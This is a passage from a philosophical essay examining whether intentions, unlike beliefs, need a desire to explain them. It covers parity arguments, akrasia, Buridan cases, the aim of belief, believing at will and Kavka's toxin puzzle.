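Hieronymi admits that some readers will find this more like an analysis of acting for a reason than an explanation of it. She compares it to saying that Erin won a match because she earned more points than her opponent, which isn't very informative. But a fuller explanation has to show how Erin earned more points, or it will explain something else, such as how her racket kept hitting the ball. Similarly, a fuller explanation of an action should show how the person came to settle the question.

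Humeans could still argue that a desire explains why a person takes a particular consideration to count in favour of acting, since Hieronymi doesn't try to explain this. However, her account doesn't explain why a person takes something to be evidence either, so a Humean would need a reason to appeal to desire for intention but not for belief.

### Believing that one will

Hieronymi thinks that believing and intending answer different sorts of question. Marušić and Schwenkler think that practical reasoning also answers a factual question, namely what one is going to do. After thinking about her sister and the fare, the woman concludes "I'll catch the 7.40", not "I ought to catch the 7.40". This conclusion is a belief, and they identify it with her intention. They agree with Anscombe that reasoning about what is good or obligatory is not practical just because of its subject, any more than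 reasoning about mince pies is.

To explain how someone could reasonably believe that something will happen just because it would be worthwhile, they use David Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. Both kinds of acceptance commit a person to the truth of what she accepts, which they think is essential to belief, but only the first has to rest on evidence of what will happen anyway. The woman believes that she will catch the train because catching it is worthwhile, not because *believing* it is, so they don't hold that people should believe whatever it would be useful to believe.

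They argue partly from how people form such beliefs. If a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, because she hopes to share a hotel room, he doesn't look for evidence about his habits. He considers whether he would enjoy the wedding, what it would cost and whether he ought to be there. This makes good sense if his decision to go *is* his belief that he will go. They also point out that "I'll be there" expresses both the intention and the belief. They say their view explains both points best, but accept that there are other explanations, such as that an intention contains a belief.

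In some well-known cases, people seem to intend to do something without believing that they will. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten carbon copies. He isn't confident that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. In Bratman's example, he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but doubts that he will, because he tends to go on autopilot once he is on his bike.

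Marušić and Schwenkler reply that intentions, like beliefs, can be partial. Someone who says that she intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix has a weak intention and a correspondingly weak belief. In other cases the intention has an unstated condition. If Petra intends to fly to Paris but knows that the airline may go on strike, she intends to fly if there is no strike, and believes that she will fly if there is no strike.

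Davidson had already objected to replies like this. The things that might stop us are endless, and if we sum them up by saying "if nothing prevents me", we learn almost nothing about the future from the belief that remains. This isn't a serious problem in Petra's case, because a friend who believes that she will fly to Paris doesn't believe that she will do so whatever happens, and we still call it a belief about the future. The problem is more serious for a basketball player who intends to sink a free throw and knows that he often misses. Marušić and Schwenkler say that his intention is conditional on his not shooting wrongly. But anyone in the crowd can believe that he will score if he doesn't shoot wrongly, just from knowing what the words mean. It is hard to see how his intention could consist in believing so little, even if he believes it for practical reasons.

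### The parity argument

One can accept that intention is like belief without accepting that they are the same state. The similarity suggests the following argument against the asymmetry, which I will call the parity argument:

1. A person's judgement that the evidence for something is sufficient can explain why she believes it, without a desire to believe what the evidence supports.
2. Judging that one has sufficient reason to do something stands to intending to do it as judging that the evidence is sufficient stands to believing.
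3. So a person's judgement that she has sufficient reason to do something can explain why she intends to do it, without a further desire.

This doesn't imply that all intentions arise in this way. But, as with Roberta, a single case would refute the asymmetry, and the woman's judgement about her promise could provide one.

The first premise is plausible. A woman who would rather not know about the delay will usually still believe there is one once she has seen the board. The second premise is harder to establish, but Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, argues for something close to it. The step from believing that it is raining to taking an umbrella is reasonable only for people with suitable desires, such as a desire to stay dry. But he thinks that, whatever one wants, the step from believing that one ought to do something to doing it is as reasonable as inferring *q* from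 *p* and "if *p*, then *q*".

His first argument starts from the umbrella. He claims that taking one because it is raining is at least as reasonable as accepting the instruction "If it's raining, take an umbrella". Accepting this instruction is in turn at least as reasonable as accepting "If it's raining, you ought to take an umbrella". He then constructs a similar series for the step from "ought" to action, where φ is something a person might do:

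- believing that you ought to φ, and so φ-ing;
- "If you ought to φ, then φ";
- "If you ought to φ, then you ought to φ".

The last of these is a tautology, so accepting it is reasonable whatever one desires. If each item is at least as reasonable as the one below it, the step from belief to action must be reasonable too.

This argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Accepting an instruction means being prepared to follow it. So when Gibbons says that it is as reasonable to accept the instruction as to accept the "ought" sentence, he already assumes that believing one ought to do something makes it reasonable to be prepared to do it. A Humean will say that this holds in the umbrella example only because people who think they ought to take an umbrella usually want to stay dry.

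Gibbons's second argument is better. He says that if you do something intentionally, you are committed to its being reasonable, because you act on something that is supposed to make it reasonable. Similarly, if you believe something, you are committed to its being true. So if a woman thinks it would be unreasonable to stay at home, and stays at home on purpose, she is committed to a contradiction, whether or not she wants to be reasonable. She could avoid it by going out, but also by changing her mind about what is reasonable, just as someone whose beliefs have an absurd consequence can give up one of them. The claim about intentional action is doubtful when someone tears up a photograph in a rage, but fairly plausible when someone has thought about what to do.

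If the second argument works, an intention can be a reasonable response to a judgement without a desire. It doesn't follow that people ever form intentions this way. Gibbons interprets the Humean theory as a claim about which steps are reasonable, and adds that nobody can tell by reflection alone that a desire is causally necessary. But many Humeans intend a causal claim, and they think something must take a person from the judgement to the intention.

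### Achilles and the Tortoise

"What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (Lewis Carroll, *Mind*, 1895) is about the trouble with requiring something extra at every step. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to make him. Achilles asks him to accept that *if* the first two statements are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion is true, and so on without end. The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion can't always require another premise.

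Suppose the woman judges that her promise gives her sufficient reason to go, and someone claims that she can't form the intention unless she also wants to do what she has sufficient reason to do. Even with this desire, she doesn't yet have the intention. If she needs a further desire to act on the judgement and the first desire, she will need another after that. If she doesn't, then she can sometimes form an intention without adding anything, and we can ask why she couldn't have done so from the judgement alone. Belief would raise the same problem, because if *every* step from a judgement to an attitude needed a further state, the woman would need one to get from judging that the evidence is sufficient to believing that the train will be late.

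Carroll's regress shows that some steps need no further state, but not which ones. A Humean can consistently say that a judgement needs a desire to go with it, but that the two together need nothing more. He can also say that the desire was never meant to be another premise. On Smith's account, a desire is a disposition, and dispositions don't start a regress. A fragile glass breaks when someone drops it, and doesn't need a further disposition to break when it is fragile and dropped.

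This is a good reply to the regress, but it makes the asymmetry harder to defend. The woman must be disposed to form intentions in line with her judgements, and also to form beliefs in line with her judgements about evidence. If the first disposition is a desire simply because it takes her from a judgement to an attitude, then so is the second, and belief depends on desire as well. If neither is a desire, the parity argument stands. The Humean therefore needs some other difference between the two dispositions.

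The difference he usually points to is that intentions lead to action, whereas belief alone moves nobody to act. In *Being Realistic About Reasons*, a review of Scanlon's 2014 book of the same name, Russell gives the example of a man who learns that someone is out to kill him. The man will take precautions if he wants to go on living, but he may welcome the news if he wishes he were dead.

This example is like the one about the umbrella. The belief that someone is out to kill him isn't a judgement about what he has reason to do, and if he wishes he were dead, he may not think he has any reason to take precautions. The parity argument is about a man who does think he has such a reason. According to Russell, Scanlon's answer is that a rational person is, by nature, generally moved by what she takes to be reasons, just as a chocolate lover is generally moved to eat what she takes to be chocolate.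 Humeans may welcome the comparison, because a chocolate lover has a desire. But a love of chocolate favours chocolate over liquorice, whereas being rational, like the readiness to act on reasons that Copp and Sobel describe, doesn't favour any particular thing in advance.

A Humean may still think that a judgement with no motivating force can't produce a state that has some. It isn't clear why not, since a cause can lack a property that its effect has, as when striking a cold match produces heat. A better question for Scanlon is why the same judgement motivates some people and not others.

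### Knowing better

Suppose the woman judges that, all things considered, she should visit her sister, but decides to spend the day in bed. This is akrasia, which is acting or intending against one's own judgement of what is best. A Humean can say that she doesn't want to go enough. He may add that if she stays home today because she lacks a desire, she must have gone to the station on other days because she had one.

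That doesn't follow. Ice on the points can stop a train, but the absence of ice doesn't pull the trains that run. The woman may have stayed in bed because a desire for warmth and sleep interfered with the process that takes her from judgement to intention on other mornings. The question for the parity argument is whether anything similar can happen between judging the evidence and believing.

Davidson thought it could. On his account, the akratic woman jumps from the prima facie judgement that staying in bed is desirable, because she is tired, to the all-out judgement that it is desirable. She breaks what he called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best in light of all the relevant reasons they have. He compared this with the requirement to believe what one's total evidence supports, which someone can break by believing what a single striking piece of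 evidence suggests. According to Ferrero, Davidson didn't think that people need an additional attitude, such as endorsing the principle, to follow it. Principles of rationality describe how the attitudes of any rational agent mostly fit together, and someone who departed from them too much would no longer count as a rational agent.

Since he takes intentions to be all-out judgements, his diagnosis commits him to saying that the woman judges outright that staying in bed is desirable. But she may insist that she knows perfectly well she ought to get up. His account also leaves out another kind of weakness. She may intend to get up at six, notice that it is six, and stay in bed. Here nothing goes wrong until after she has formed the intention.

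Scanlon gives an example of akrasia in belief. A man judges that Jones is an artful deceiver, but when they are together, Jones seems so warm that the man finds himself thinking he can rely on him after all. For Scanlon, believing something involves both judging it true and being disposed to feel convinced of it, to remember it when it matters and to reason from it. In akrasia, these dispositions fail to match the judgement.

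Some philosophers think that nobody can believe something against their better judgement, or have an "akratic" belief. Chislenko (2016), in *Intention and Normative Belief*, answers three of their arguments. One is that once a person thinks there is conclusive reason not to believe something, any apparent reason to believe it loses its force. Chislenko replies that this covers only some cases and has counterexamples. Another is that akratic belief is like the absurd thought "It's raining, but I don't believe it." But someone who believes that it is raining, and also believes that she shouldn't believe it, need never combine the two in one thought. The third is that we find out whether we believe something by asking whether it is true, which seems to leave no room for a belief we reject. Chislenko points out that this method sometimes fails; for example, a person may tell others that Jones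 is a fraud but keep confiding in him.

Chislenko uses akratic belief to defend the bolder theory that an intention to do something just is a belief that one ought to do it. The woman in bed must then believe both that she ought to visit her sister and that she ought to stay where she is. This seems a lot to attribute to everyone who stays in bed too long, though Chislenko thinks that people often have conflicting beliefs without noticing them all.

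Akrasia does seem to be more common in intention than in belief. Someone who learns that a departure board is broken will probably no longer be tempted to believe the delay it shows, but someone who has decided to get out of a warm bed may still be tempted to stay. Desire may well explain this difference. But explaining why people sometimes don't intend what they judge best doesn't support the claim that they need a desire when they do.

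Akrasia is also a test for the view that intentions are beliefs. Marušić and Schwenkler discuss Sarah Paul's version of Anna Karenina's story, in which Anna thinks about her reputation and her children and decides to leave her lover. Her passion for him is so strong that she won't try, and an observer may conclude that she never intended to. But she seems to believe that she will leave, so she would have a practical belief without an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that she doesn't really believe it either. If her lover asked whether she was leaving him, she probably wouldn't say yes, and she isn't arranging her life as if she were.

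Philip Clark has pressed this objection further with the case of a boxer who takes a bribe and decides to go down in the third round, but who may not be moved by that decision. On his view, she intends to go down only if she really *is going to*, in the sense in which a branch can be going to fall even if someone removes it first. Her belief that she will go down is necessary for the intention but isn't part of it, much as a planet requires a star that isn't part of it. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler replies that in the central case, when a person believes on the basis of practical reasoning that she is going to do something, this belief makes it the case that she is going to do it. If so, at least one kind of belief does move people. But the boxer whose decision doesn't move her isn't a central case, and a Humean will ask what people in the central cases have that she lacks.

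### Two bookshops

Another problem for these accounts, which Bratman raised against Davidson, is that people can form an intention when they think the alternatives are equally good. Suppose a man can stop at either of two bookshops on his way home, Kepler's or Printer's Inc., but not both. He finds them equally attractive and decides on Kepler's. If his intention is an all-out judgement that stopping at Kepler's is *at least as good* as the alternative, then he judges the same of Printer's Inc., so he should intend to stop at both, which he knows is impossible. If his intention is a judgement that stopping at Kepler's is *better*, then he can't intend to stop at either shop, because he judges neither better. But people often make such choices. Philosophers call them Buridan cases, after the story of an ass that starves between two identical bundles of hay.

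The case of Buridan's ass also seems to show a difference between intention and belief. If the evidence about which bundle has more hay is equally balanced, the ass can reasonably pick one and eat it, but it can't reasonably pick one and believe that it is the larger. Dellsén and Sharadin (2017), in *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass*, report that Gilbert Harman, Hieronymi and Ruth Weintraub see this as a difference between practical and theoretical reasoning.

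Dellsén and Sharadin deny such a difference. They argue that we should compare beliefs with intentions, not with actions, and that both come in degrees. A father may intend very strongly to buy his daughter a birthday present, less strongly to make it a book, and even less strongly to make it one about Winnie-the-Pooh. They also borrow an example of a tourist, Susan, who intends to visit each of 20 cathedrals but intends to skip one, because she can afford only 19 entrance fees. Her intentions are inconsistent if intending is all or nothing, but they needn't be if it comes in degrees.

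They then propose the same rule for both attitudes, that it is rational to believe or intend one thing more strongly than another only if there are stronger reasons to believe or intend it. So the ass should intend equally to go left and to go right, while strongly intending to go one way or the other. It can then go left without being irrational, because an action can be rational even if it isn't intended more strongly than its alternatives.

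This works quite well for the ass, which eats at once, but less well for the man, who may decide on Kepler's at lunchtime and then tell a friend to meet him there. By then he seems to intend to stop at Kepler's and not to intend to stop at Printer's Inc., though he had no more reason to choose one than the other. Dellsén and Sharadin's rule doesn't apply to someone who has no intention of any degree about the other shop, but the man has considered both. Their account seems to imply that he should have stayed undecided until he reached the turning.

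Chislenko suggests that in such cases people decide to "just pick" an option, and that the picking isn't intentional. This too seems wrong about someone who has told his friend where he will be. Hieronymi has a simpler answer, because she allows that a person can settle, for no particular reason, whether to act. The man could likewise judge that he has *sufficient* reason to go to Kepler's without judging that he has more reason to go there. He also has sufficient reason to go to Printer's Inc., but he doesn't have to act on both.

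Intention still differs from belief. Evidence can't be sufficient for each of two incompatible propositions at once, and people don't seem able to settle a factual question by picking an answer, though whether anyone can believe at will is a further question. So the second premise of the parity argument is only partly true. The woman may still have other options after judging that she has sufficient reason to do something, but only one conclusion is open to her when she judges that the evidence is sufficient.

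However, this difference doesn't support the view that intention depends on desire. The man wants to go to each bookshop equally, so his desires don't explain why he chose Kepler's any better than his judgements do. A Humean might say he must have had a slightly stronger desire for Kepler's when he chose, but there is no more evidence for that than for a slightly more favourable judgement.

### What is left for desire

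Even if the parity argument is sound, many intentions clearly involve desires. When a hungry man decides to make lunch, he isn't usually moved by a judgement that would have moved him just as well on a full stomach. Philosophers who think of intentions as judgements can account for this in more than one way.

On one view, desires supply some of the considerations that people judge. The woman who has been missing her sister may count the fact that she would enjoy the visit as a reason to go. Or, as Scanlon's account of desire suggests, her longing may keep reminding her how kind her sister once was. Desire then affects her intention through her judgement, and the woman who is thinking only of her promise needs no such desire to form her intention.

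Marušić and Schwenkler think that intentions are beliefs, but they still give desire a part in practical reasoning. A person reasons practically, they say, when she concludes that she will do something because it seems a suitable way to do, get or become something she desires. They add that reasoning may also determine what she desires. So they can agree with defenders of the asymmetry that an intention, unlike other beliefs, rests on reasoning about how to achieve an end, without agreeing that the person desired the end before she did any reasoning.

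Other philosophers build something like a desire into the intention itself. Kieran Setiya holds that to intend to do something is to believe that one is going to do it, where this belief also moves one to do it. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman treats an intention as an expectation that a person tends to fulfil because she wants to understand what she is doing. If she expects to go to the station and finds herself walking to the park, she will be puzzled, and her wish to avoid that helps keep her walking to the station.

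Sinhababu treats an intention as a desire accompanied by beliefs about how one will act. Marušić and Schwenkler object that a person can want very much to do something without being any more settled on doing it. They think that if an intention is a desire with beliefs attached, the beliefs, rather than the desire, must make the person settled.

None of these proposals quite gives defenders of the asymmetry what they need, which is a desire for the person's end that explains why she has the intention. If Setiya is right, the motivating element is part of the intention, so it can't explain why she formed the intention. The desire in Sinhababu's account may have existed before the intention, but the fact that an intention contains it doesn't show that it did. The desire in Velleman's account does exist beforehand, but it is a desire to understand what she is doing, which she would have had even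 if she had decided to do something else.

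## Whether belief has an end of its own

The fifth premise of the argument for the asymmetry is that belief has no end, so evidence can explain a belief without a desire. Yet philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. Taken literally, this means that the woman who believes that her train will be late is pursuing something, much as she is when she intends to catch it. Defenders of the asymmetry would then have to concede either that her belief also depends on a desire, perhaps for the truth, or that people can pursue an end without a desire that explains their doing so.

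### Three readings of a slogan

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Bernard Williams used the slogan "beliefs aim at truth" in 1973 to sum up several facts: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and "I believe it" is a qualified way of claiming that it is true. None of these facts involves an end. Later philosophers have used the slogan for a single feature that is supposed to distinguish belief from other attitudes. For example, there is nothing wrong with imagining that snow is black, but there is something wrong with believing it. Direction of fit won't explain this difference if, as Archer holds, fantasies and assumptions have the same direction of fit as beliefs.

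This feature could be any of the following:

- a goal: the believer is trying to get at the truth;
- a function: the system that forms her beliefs has the job of producing true ones;
- a standard: a belief is correct only if it is true.

Only a goal would make belief purposive in the way that intention is. The woman's kidneys have the function of filtering her blood, and would have it even if she had never heard of kidneys, so we don't explain what they do by what she wants. A standard can also apply to her without being her goal. Part of being a citizen is having certain duties, and citizens who don't care about those duties still have them. The fifth premise should therefore say that a person needn't have an end in believing something. That can be so even if her belief has a function and she ought not to hold it unless it is true.

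### Believing as trying to get it right

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen proposed in 2006 that to believe something is to accept it with the goal of getting right whether it is true. He compared believing with concealing. A man who puts a letter in a drawer is concealing it only if his goal is to keep somebody from finding it. Similarly, on his view, accepting something counts as believing it because of the purpose with which one accepts it.

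This would explain why false beliefs are failures, since they miss the believer's goal, and why she relies on evidence, since that is how to reach it. Atkinson (2019), in *Weighing Aims in Doxastic Deliberation*, adds that the explanation needs only goals and the processes that serve them, whereas a standard of correctness may seem more mysterious. The view is also plausible when people are working something out. Vermaire (2024) describes Winifred, who infers from things she already believes that she can't buy gin today, and reports that many philosophers think people make such inferences in pursuit of truth.

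But people form most of their beliefs without working anything out. The woman feels rain on her face and believes that it is raining. Steglich-Petersen accepts that nobody need have a purpose in such cases. He counts these states as beliefs because they are to some degree suited to the aim that someone would have if she set out to form a belief. David Velleman likewise thought that truth is sometimes a person's own aim in making a judgement, and that at other times her cognitive systems regulate her beliefs for truth without her intending it. These qualifications are sensible, but in making them both philosophers concede to defenders of the asymmetry that the woman has no end in believing that it is raining. The remaining dispute is about beliefs that people form by considering a question.

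Even there, evidence can produce a belief that serves no goal of the believer's. Thomas Kelly pointed out that people often have no interest in a matter, or would rather have no belief about it, and that evidence still gives them reason to believe. Suppose the woman is halfway through a detective novel when two passengers begin discussing how it ends. She doesn't want to know, but she hears that the doctor did it and believes it. Her belief can't be explained by a general goal of believing whatever is true, because nobody wants to believe every truth, however trivial. Steglich-Petersen (2017), in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, says that people aim at truth only about particular questions or kinds of question. The woman had no such aim about the novel's ending, which she was trying not to learn.

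### The teacher and the broken window

Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, compares believing with guessing. Guessing has truth as its goal, since someone who doesn't intend to guess right isn't really guessing. A quiz show contestant can weigh this goal against others, and may decide that a guess isn't worth the money he could lose. He can also choose when to stop thinking and answer. Belief differs in both respects. A woman offered a large reward for believing that it isn't sunny has a reason to try to acquire that belief, but she can't weigh the money against the evidence of sunshine when she considers whether it is sunny. Nor does she choose when the evidence convinces her. Owens concludes that believing isn't purposive in any interesting sense.

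Nishi Shah and Velleman reply that people can choose when to guess because a guess is an act, whereas a belief is a state. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* takes another difference from Ernest Sosa, that people will guess on little evidence but won't judge on it. Sosa thinks someone who judges has the more demanding aim of getting the answer right through competence. Neither difference explains why the aim of belief doesn't compete with other aims, because people can also ask whether a demanding aim is worth pursuing.

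Steglich-Petersen thinks that the aim of believing what is true does compete with a person's other aims, but at an earlier stage, when she decides whether to look into a question. A teacher may want to know which pupil broke a window, but also want to avoid scolding the culprit. She can weigh these aims and decide not to find out. If she does try to find out, only evidence will matter, because she is now carrying out the aim of believing what is true about the window. Similarly, if a man has resolved to go to a restaurant if and only if it has good reviews, only the reviews matter when he considers whether to go.

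In *A defence of Owens' exclusivity objection to beliefs having aims*, Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2013) object that deliberating about whether to form a belief isn't part of forming it. Steglich-Petersen agrees that the teacher deliberates about two different things, but holds that the aim she first considers adopting is the same one that later restricts her to considering evidence.

If the teacher gives up her aim of finding out who did it, and a boy then walks in with a cricket bat and glass in his hair, she will still believe that he did it. But if the man gives up his resolution about the restaurant, he will no longer go there because of good reviews. So the teacher's aim explains whether she investigates, which is an action, but it doesn't seem to be what makes her believe the evidence when she has it.

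Conor McHugh defends the goal differently, by denying that only evidence counts. He thinks evidence can be strong enough to allow a belief without compelling it. If several reliable witnesses say that your friend committed a terrible crime, you might hold back from believing it partly for the sake of the friendship. Atkinson replies that someone who does this doesn't seem to be pursuing the truth. He also suggests that such a person may believe the friend is guilty but act as though he weren't, in case the belief is mistaken. Even if McHugh is right, friendship only affects whether you make up your mind. If you come to believe that your friend is guilty, you will believe it because of the witnesses.

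*How to Judge Intentionally* grants that nobody can intend to judge *that* the train will be late, but argues that a person can intend to judge *whether* it will be. A man who flips a light switch on purpose doesn't intend the exact force he uses. Similarly, a woman can intend to settle a question and leave the answer to the evidence. She may check the board because she wants to know whether she has time for coffee. Her desire explains why she has a view about the train, but not why she has the view that it will be late.

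Similarly, with intention, she may want to have her Saturday settled one way or the other, but that desire doesn't explain why she settles on visiting her sister. The asymmetry between belief and intention concerns desires that explain *what* a person intends.

### Shah's norm

Shah argues that a goal couldn't explain how truth governs belief, because people's beliefs depend on evidence more in some circumstances than in others. When the woman asks herself whether to believe that the train will be late, she considers whether it will be late, and nothing else seems relevant. But people who aren't deliberating often believe what they would like to be true. A goal of truth weak enough to allow this doesn't explain why only evidence counts in deliberation, and one strong enough to explain that seems to rule out wishful thinking. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and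 the Aim of Belief*, accepts that finding an aim that is neither too weak nor too strong is a fundamental challenge.

Shah's solution is that the concept of belief includes a norm that a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who asks herself whether to believe something is using this concept, so only evidence will move her. Wishful thinkers haven't asked themselves this question. The usual objection is that norms don't generally have this effect on people who accept them. A driver can know the speed limit and exceed it, so Shah needs to explain why nobody who deliberates about what to believe ever ignores the norm of truth. Shah and Velleman later combined the norm with a mechanism that regulates belief when people aren't deliberating. *No Epistemic Norm or Aim Needed* (2020) argues that we need neither a norm nor an aim if we pay attention to how conscious reasoning works and to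 the concept of belief.

If Shah is right, belief has no end in the relevant sense, as the fifth premise requires. But a Humean should hesitate to accept his account, on which someone who understands a norm for an attitude is moved to comply with it, apparently without needing a desire to comply. If this can happen with belief, the Humean has to explain why it can't happen with intention.

### Wishful thinking

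A woman who hopes that her train will be delayed may believe, mainly because of that hope, that it will be. Defenders of the asymmetry between intention and belief set this case aside on the ground that her hope isn't her reason for the belief, but they need an argument for doing so.

Kearl, in *Epistemic Control Without Voluntarism*, gives two examples that we can compare with hers. Ham draws 99 balls from an urn of 100, and all of them are black. Somebody then hits him on the head with a hammer, which makes him confident that the last ball is black too. This just happens to him, and he hasn't inferred anything. Tia also draws 99 black balls, but a strange, deep-seated desire to draw balls of many colours clouds her judgement, and she concludes that the last ball isn't black. Kearl thinks that Tia does make an inference, but that it is irrational because it rests partly on considerations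 irrelevant to whether the ball is black.

Wishful thinking seems to be a kind of thinking, not something that merely happens to a person, but the desire behind it isn't one of the person's reasons for the belief. The woman who hopes for a delay may dwell on the crowded platform and avoid looking at the board. If a friend asks why she thinks the train will be late, she will mention the crowd. Her hope has affected which evidence she notices and how much weight she gives it, but she doesn't infer from her hope that the train will be late. If she realises that her hope is all she has to go on, she will have to find better support for the belief or become less sure of it, whereas she has nothing to reconsider if she realises that she is catching the train because she would like to see her sister.

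A visit's being pleasant is a reason to intend it, but a delay's being convenient isn't a reason to believe that there will be one. This difference between belief and intention is real, but we can describe it without mentioning desires.

### Believing at will

If people could believe things at will, a desire could explain a belief in much the way it explains going for a walk. Williams argued that they can't. Someone who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true. But a belief is supposed to represent how things are, so they couldn't regard it as a belief unless they forgot how they had acquired it. And if they always had to forget, they could never know that they had the ability.

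*Believing at Will* (Hieronymi 2009) discusses Jonathan Bennett's answer, a story about a community called Credam. Its members sometimes decide to believe something they have thought fairly plausible but rejected on balance. When it works, they forget having decided. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, though he can't identify any present belief he acquired this way. The story seems coherent, so forgetting the decision doesn't make believing at will impossible.

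Hieronymi thinks that the Credamites still don't believe at will. They *make* themselves believe, as anyone can by a longer route. Richard Feldman's example is that if you want to believe that the lights are on in your office, you can turn them on. A Credamite skips the intermediate steps, but this only makes producing the belief easier. If someone could make soup just by deciding that there should be soup, he would skip the cooking, but making soup would be no more voluntary than it is now, and the soup would still be a product of what he did.

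Hieronymi supports this by considering what a person has to answer for. Someone who decides to make soup can immediately be asked whether it is worth dirtying a pan, even if he never starts cooking. But suppose a Credamite decides to believe something and his ability to do so fails. We can ask him why he wanted to believe it, but not why he thinks it is true, because he doesn't think it is. His decision therefore didn't commit him to its truth, though it would have if believing were the very thing he had decided to do. To believe at will, he would have to settle whether something is true using considerations that he doesn't think settle it. She compares this to subtracting two by adding one.

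Kieran Setiya objects that this proves too much. He distinguishes believing, which is a state like being tall, from forming a belief, which a person can finish doing. He thinks people can intend only the second kind of thing, so the question should be whether they can form beliefs at will. But Hieronymi's argument would show that nobody can even intend to form a belief. Setiya thinks people clearly can, since a man may intend to form a certain belief next month without having considered how. Hieronymi can reply that this man intends to cause himself to have the belief. She also thinks believing is something people go on doing for reasons, although it isn't an action. She therefore resists treating belief as a state that people create and then leave alone, like a document on a hard drive.

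Setiya explains the impossibility differently. In a passage that *How to Judge Intentionally* quotes, he says that if you do one thing by doing another, the second must be an instance or a part of the first, not just a cause of it. You can make yourself blush by dropping your trousers in public, but you aren't then blushing intentionally. He thinks investigating a question similarly only causes a judgement. In *Epistemic agency*, Setiya (2013) adds that people believe things for reasons but aren't active in belief in any further sense.

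Williams and Hieronymi disagree about what sort of thing believing is, but neither gives the believer an end in believing. Hieronymi's explanation of why people can't believe at will doesn't depend on anything special about truth, so unlike Williams's, it also applies to intention. She thinks people can't believe at will because someone who believes something has answered a question other than whether the belief would be good to have. Someone who intends something has also answered a question other than whether the intention would be good to have, so if she is right, people can't intend at will either.

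### A million dollars for an intention

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel unwell but do you no serious harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid. By the time you would drink it, you will either have the money or have lost your chance of it, so you know now that you will have no reason to drink it.

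It seems that you can't form the intention just because you want the money. Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, compares this with a belief that would improve your chances of getting an attractive job. The job may be a reason for having the belief, but you can't simply believe it for that reason. Heuer doesn't think reasons for intending and reasons for believing are parallel in general, but they seem to be in this respect.

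Some philosophers have tried to show that a rational person could intend to drink the toxin. They argue that she would rather drink it and be rich than do neither, and that once she has the intention she is committed to drinking unless something changes, so perhaps she can adopt the whole plan. Heuer replies that if intending to drink would commit her to drinking, knowing that she needn't drink to get the money should stop her from forming the intention.

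She could get the intention indirectly, if the billionaire allowed it. For example, she could promise a friend that she would drink the toxin, which would give her a reason to drink it. This is like turning on the lights in order to believe that they are on. In both cases, the person changes the facts so that she has an ordinary reason for the attitude she wants.

We seldom notice that we can't intend at will, because a benefit of intending to do something is often also a reason to do it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a friend would be hurt if you didn't intend to come to her party. You can decide to go for that reason, and then you intend to go. In another, a man's partner is distressed that he has no intention of marrying. He would happily have the intention if he could avoid the marriage, and he may even have a way to ensure that the wedding never happens. But he still can't form the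 intention unless he thinks his partner's distress is reason enough to marry.

### Rinard's equal treatment

In *No Exception for Belief* (2017), Susanna Rinard defends a principle she calls Equal Treatment, on which whatever makes other states rational also makes beliefs rational. If wearing a raincoat is rational just when it has the best expected results, then the same is true of holding a belief. She rejects both the view that evidence alone makes a belief rational and the view that beliefs are rational in two separate senses, one of which concerns only evidence.

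This principle is about what people should believe, not what explains their beliefs, so someone could accept it and still think that nobody can believe something because believing it would benefit them. But Rinard has also argued that people can believe for practical reasons. She is willing to grant that nobody can believe something without evidence, but replies that evidence can help produce a belief without being the person's reason for holding it. Suppose a man will recover better from an operation if he expects to do well. He reads only about patients who did well, and comes to believe that he will too. Rinard could say that he believes this because of the benefit, and that the reading only enabled him to believe it.

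Hieronymi would say that the benefit is his reason for *getting himself* to believe that he will do well. This seems the better description, because the benefit wouldn't keep him believing it if he decided that the other patients' recoveries showed nothing about his own. If we did accept Rinard's description, we should describe intentions the same way and say that the woman who promises her friend that she will drink the toxin intends to drink it for the sake of the million dollars. Treating belief and action alike would then let desires explain more beliefs and more intentions, but it wouldn't follow that every belief needs a desire, since the woman who overhears the end of the novel still has no desire that explains her belief.

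### Benefits of the attitude and ends of the action

A desire for what an intended action would achieve can often explain the intention in the ordinary way, as when the woman intends to catch the train because she wants to see her sister. The toxin puzzle suggests that a desire for the benefits of having the intention doesn't explain it in that way.

A desire for the benefits of having a belief doesn't explain the belief in the ordinary way either. It is hard to find a counterpart in belief to wanting what an action would achieve. The nearest thing may be wanting what the believed fact would bring, such as time for coffee if the train is late, but forming a belief because of that desire is wishful thinking. So the fifth premise is still fairly plausible, provided it is about the believer's ends and not about the functions of belief or the standards for it.

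There may be one large exception. If Marušić and Schwenkler are right that the woman's intention is her belief that she will catch the train, she holds at least one belief because of what an action would achieve. On their view, the difference we have found is between beliefs about one's own future actions that are formed by practical reasoning and all other beliefs.

The toxin puzzle doesn't show that intentions need desires, though it may seem to because the story is about someone who wants money. Suppose instead that the billionaire will give the million dollars to famine relief, and that the woman has no particular feelings about famine but judges that she ought to get the money to the people who need it. She will find it just as hard to intend to drink the toxin. Her judgement is about the benefits of having the intention, and it fails to produce the intention for the same reason that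 a desire for those benefits does. If she judged that she ought to *drink* the toxin, say because she had promised to, nothing in the puzzle suggests that she would also need a desire before she could intend to.

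## Bratman's planning theory and intentions that come from earlier intentions

Michael Bratman built his planning theory around intentions that people form because of intentions they already have. On Friday evening the woman intends to set her alarm for half past six because she has intended since Wednesday to catch the 7.40 on Saturday. She needn't long to see her sister at that moment, or judge again that she ought to go. If a flatmate asks why she is getting up so early, she can say that she is catching the 7.40.

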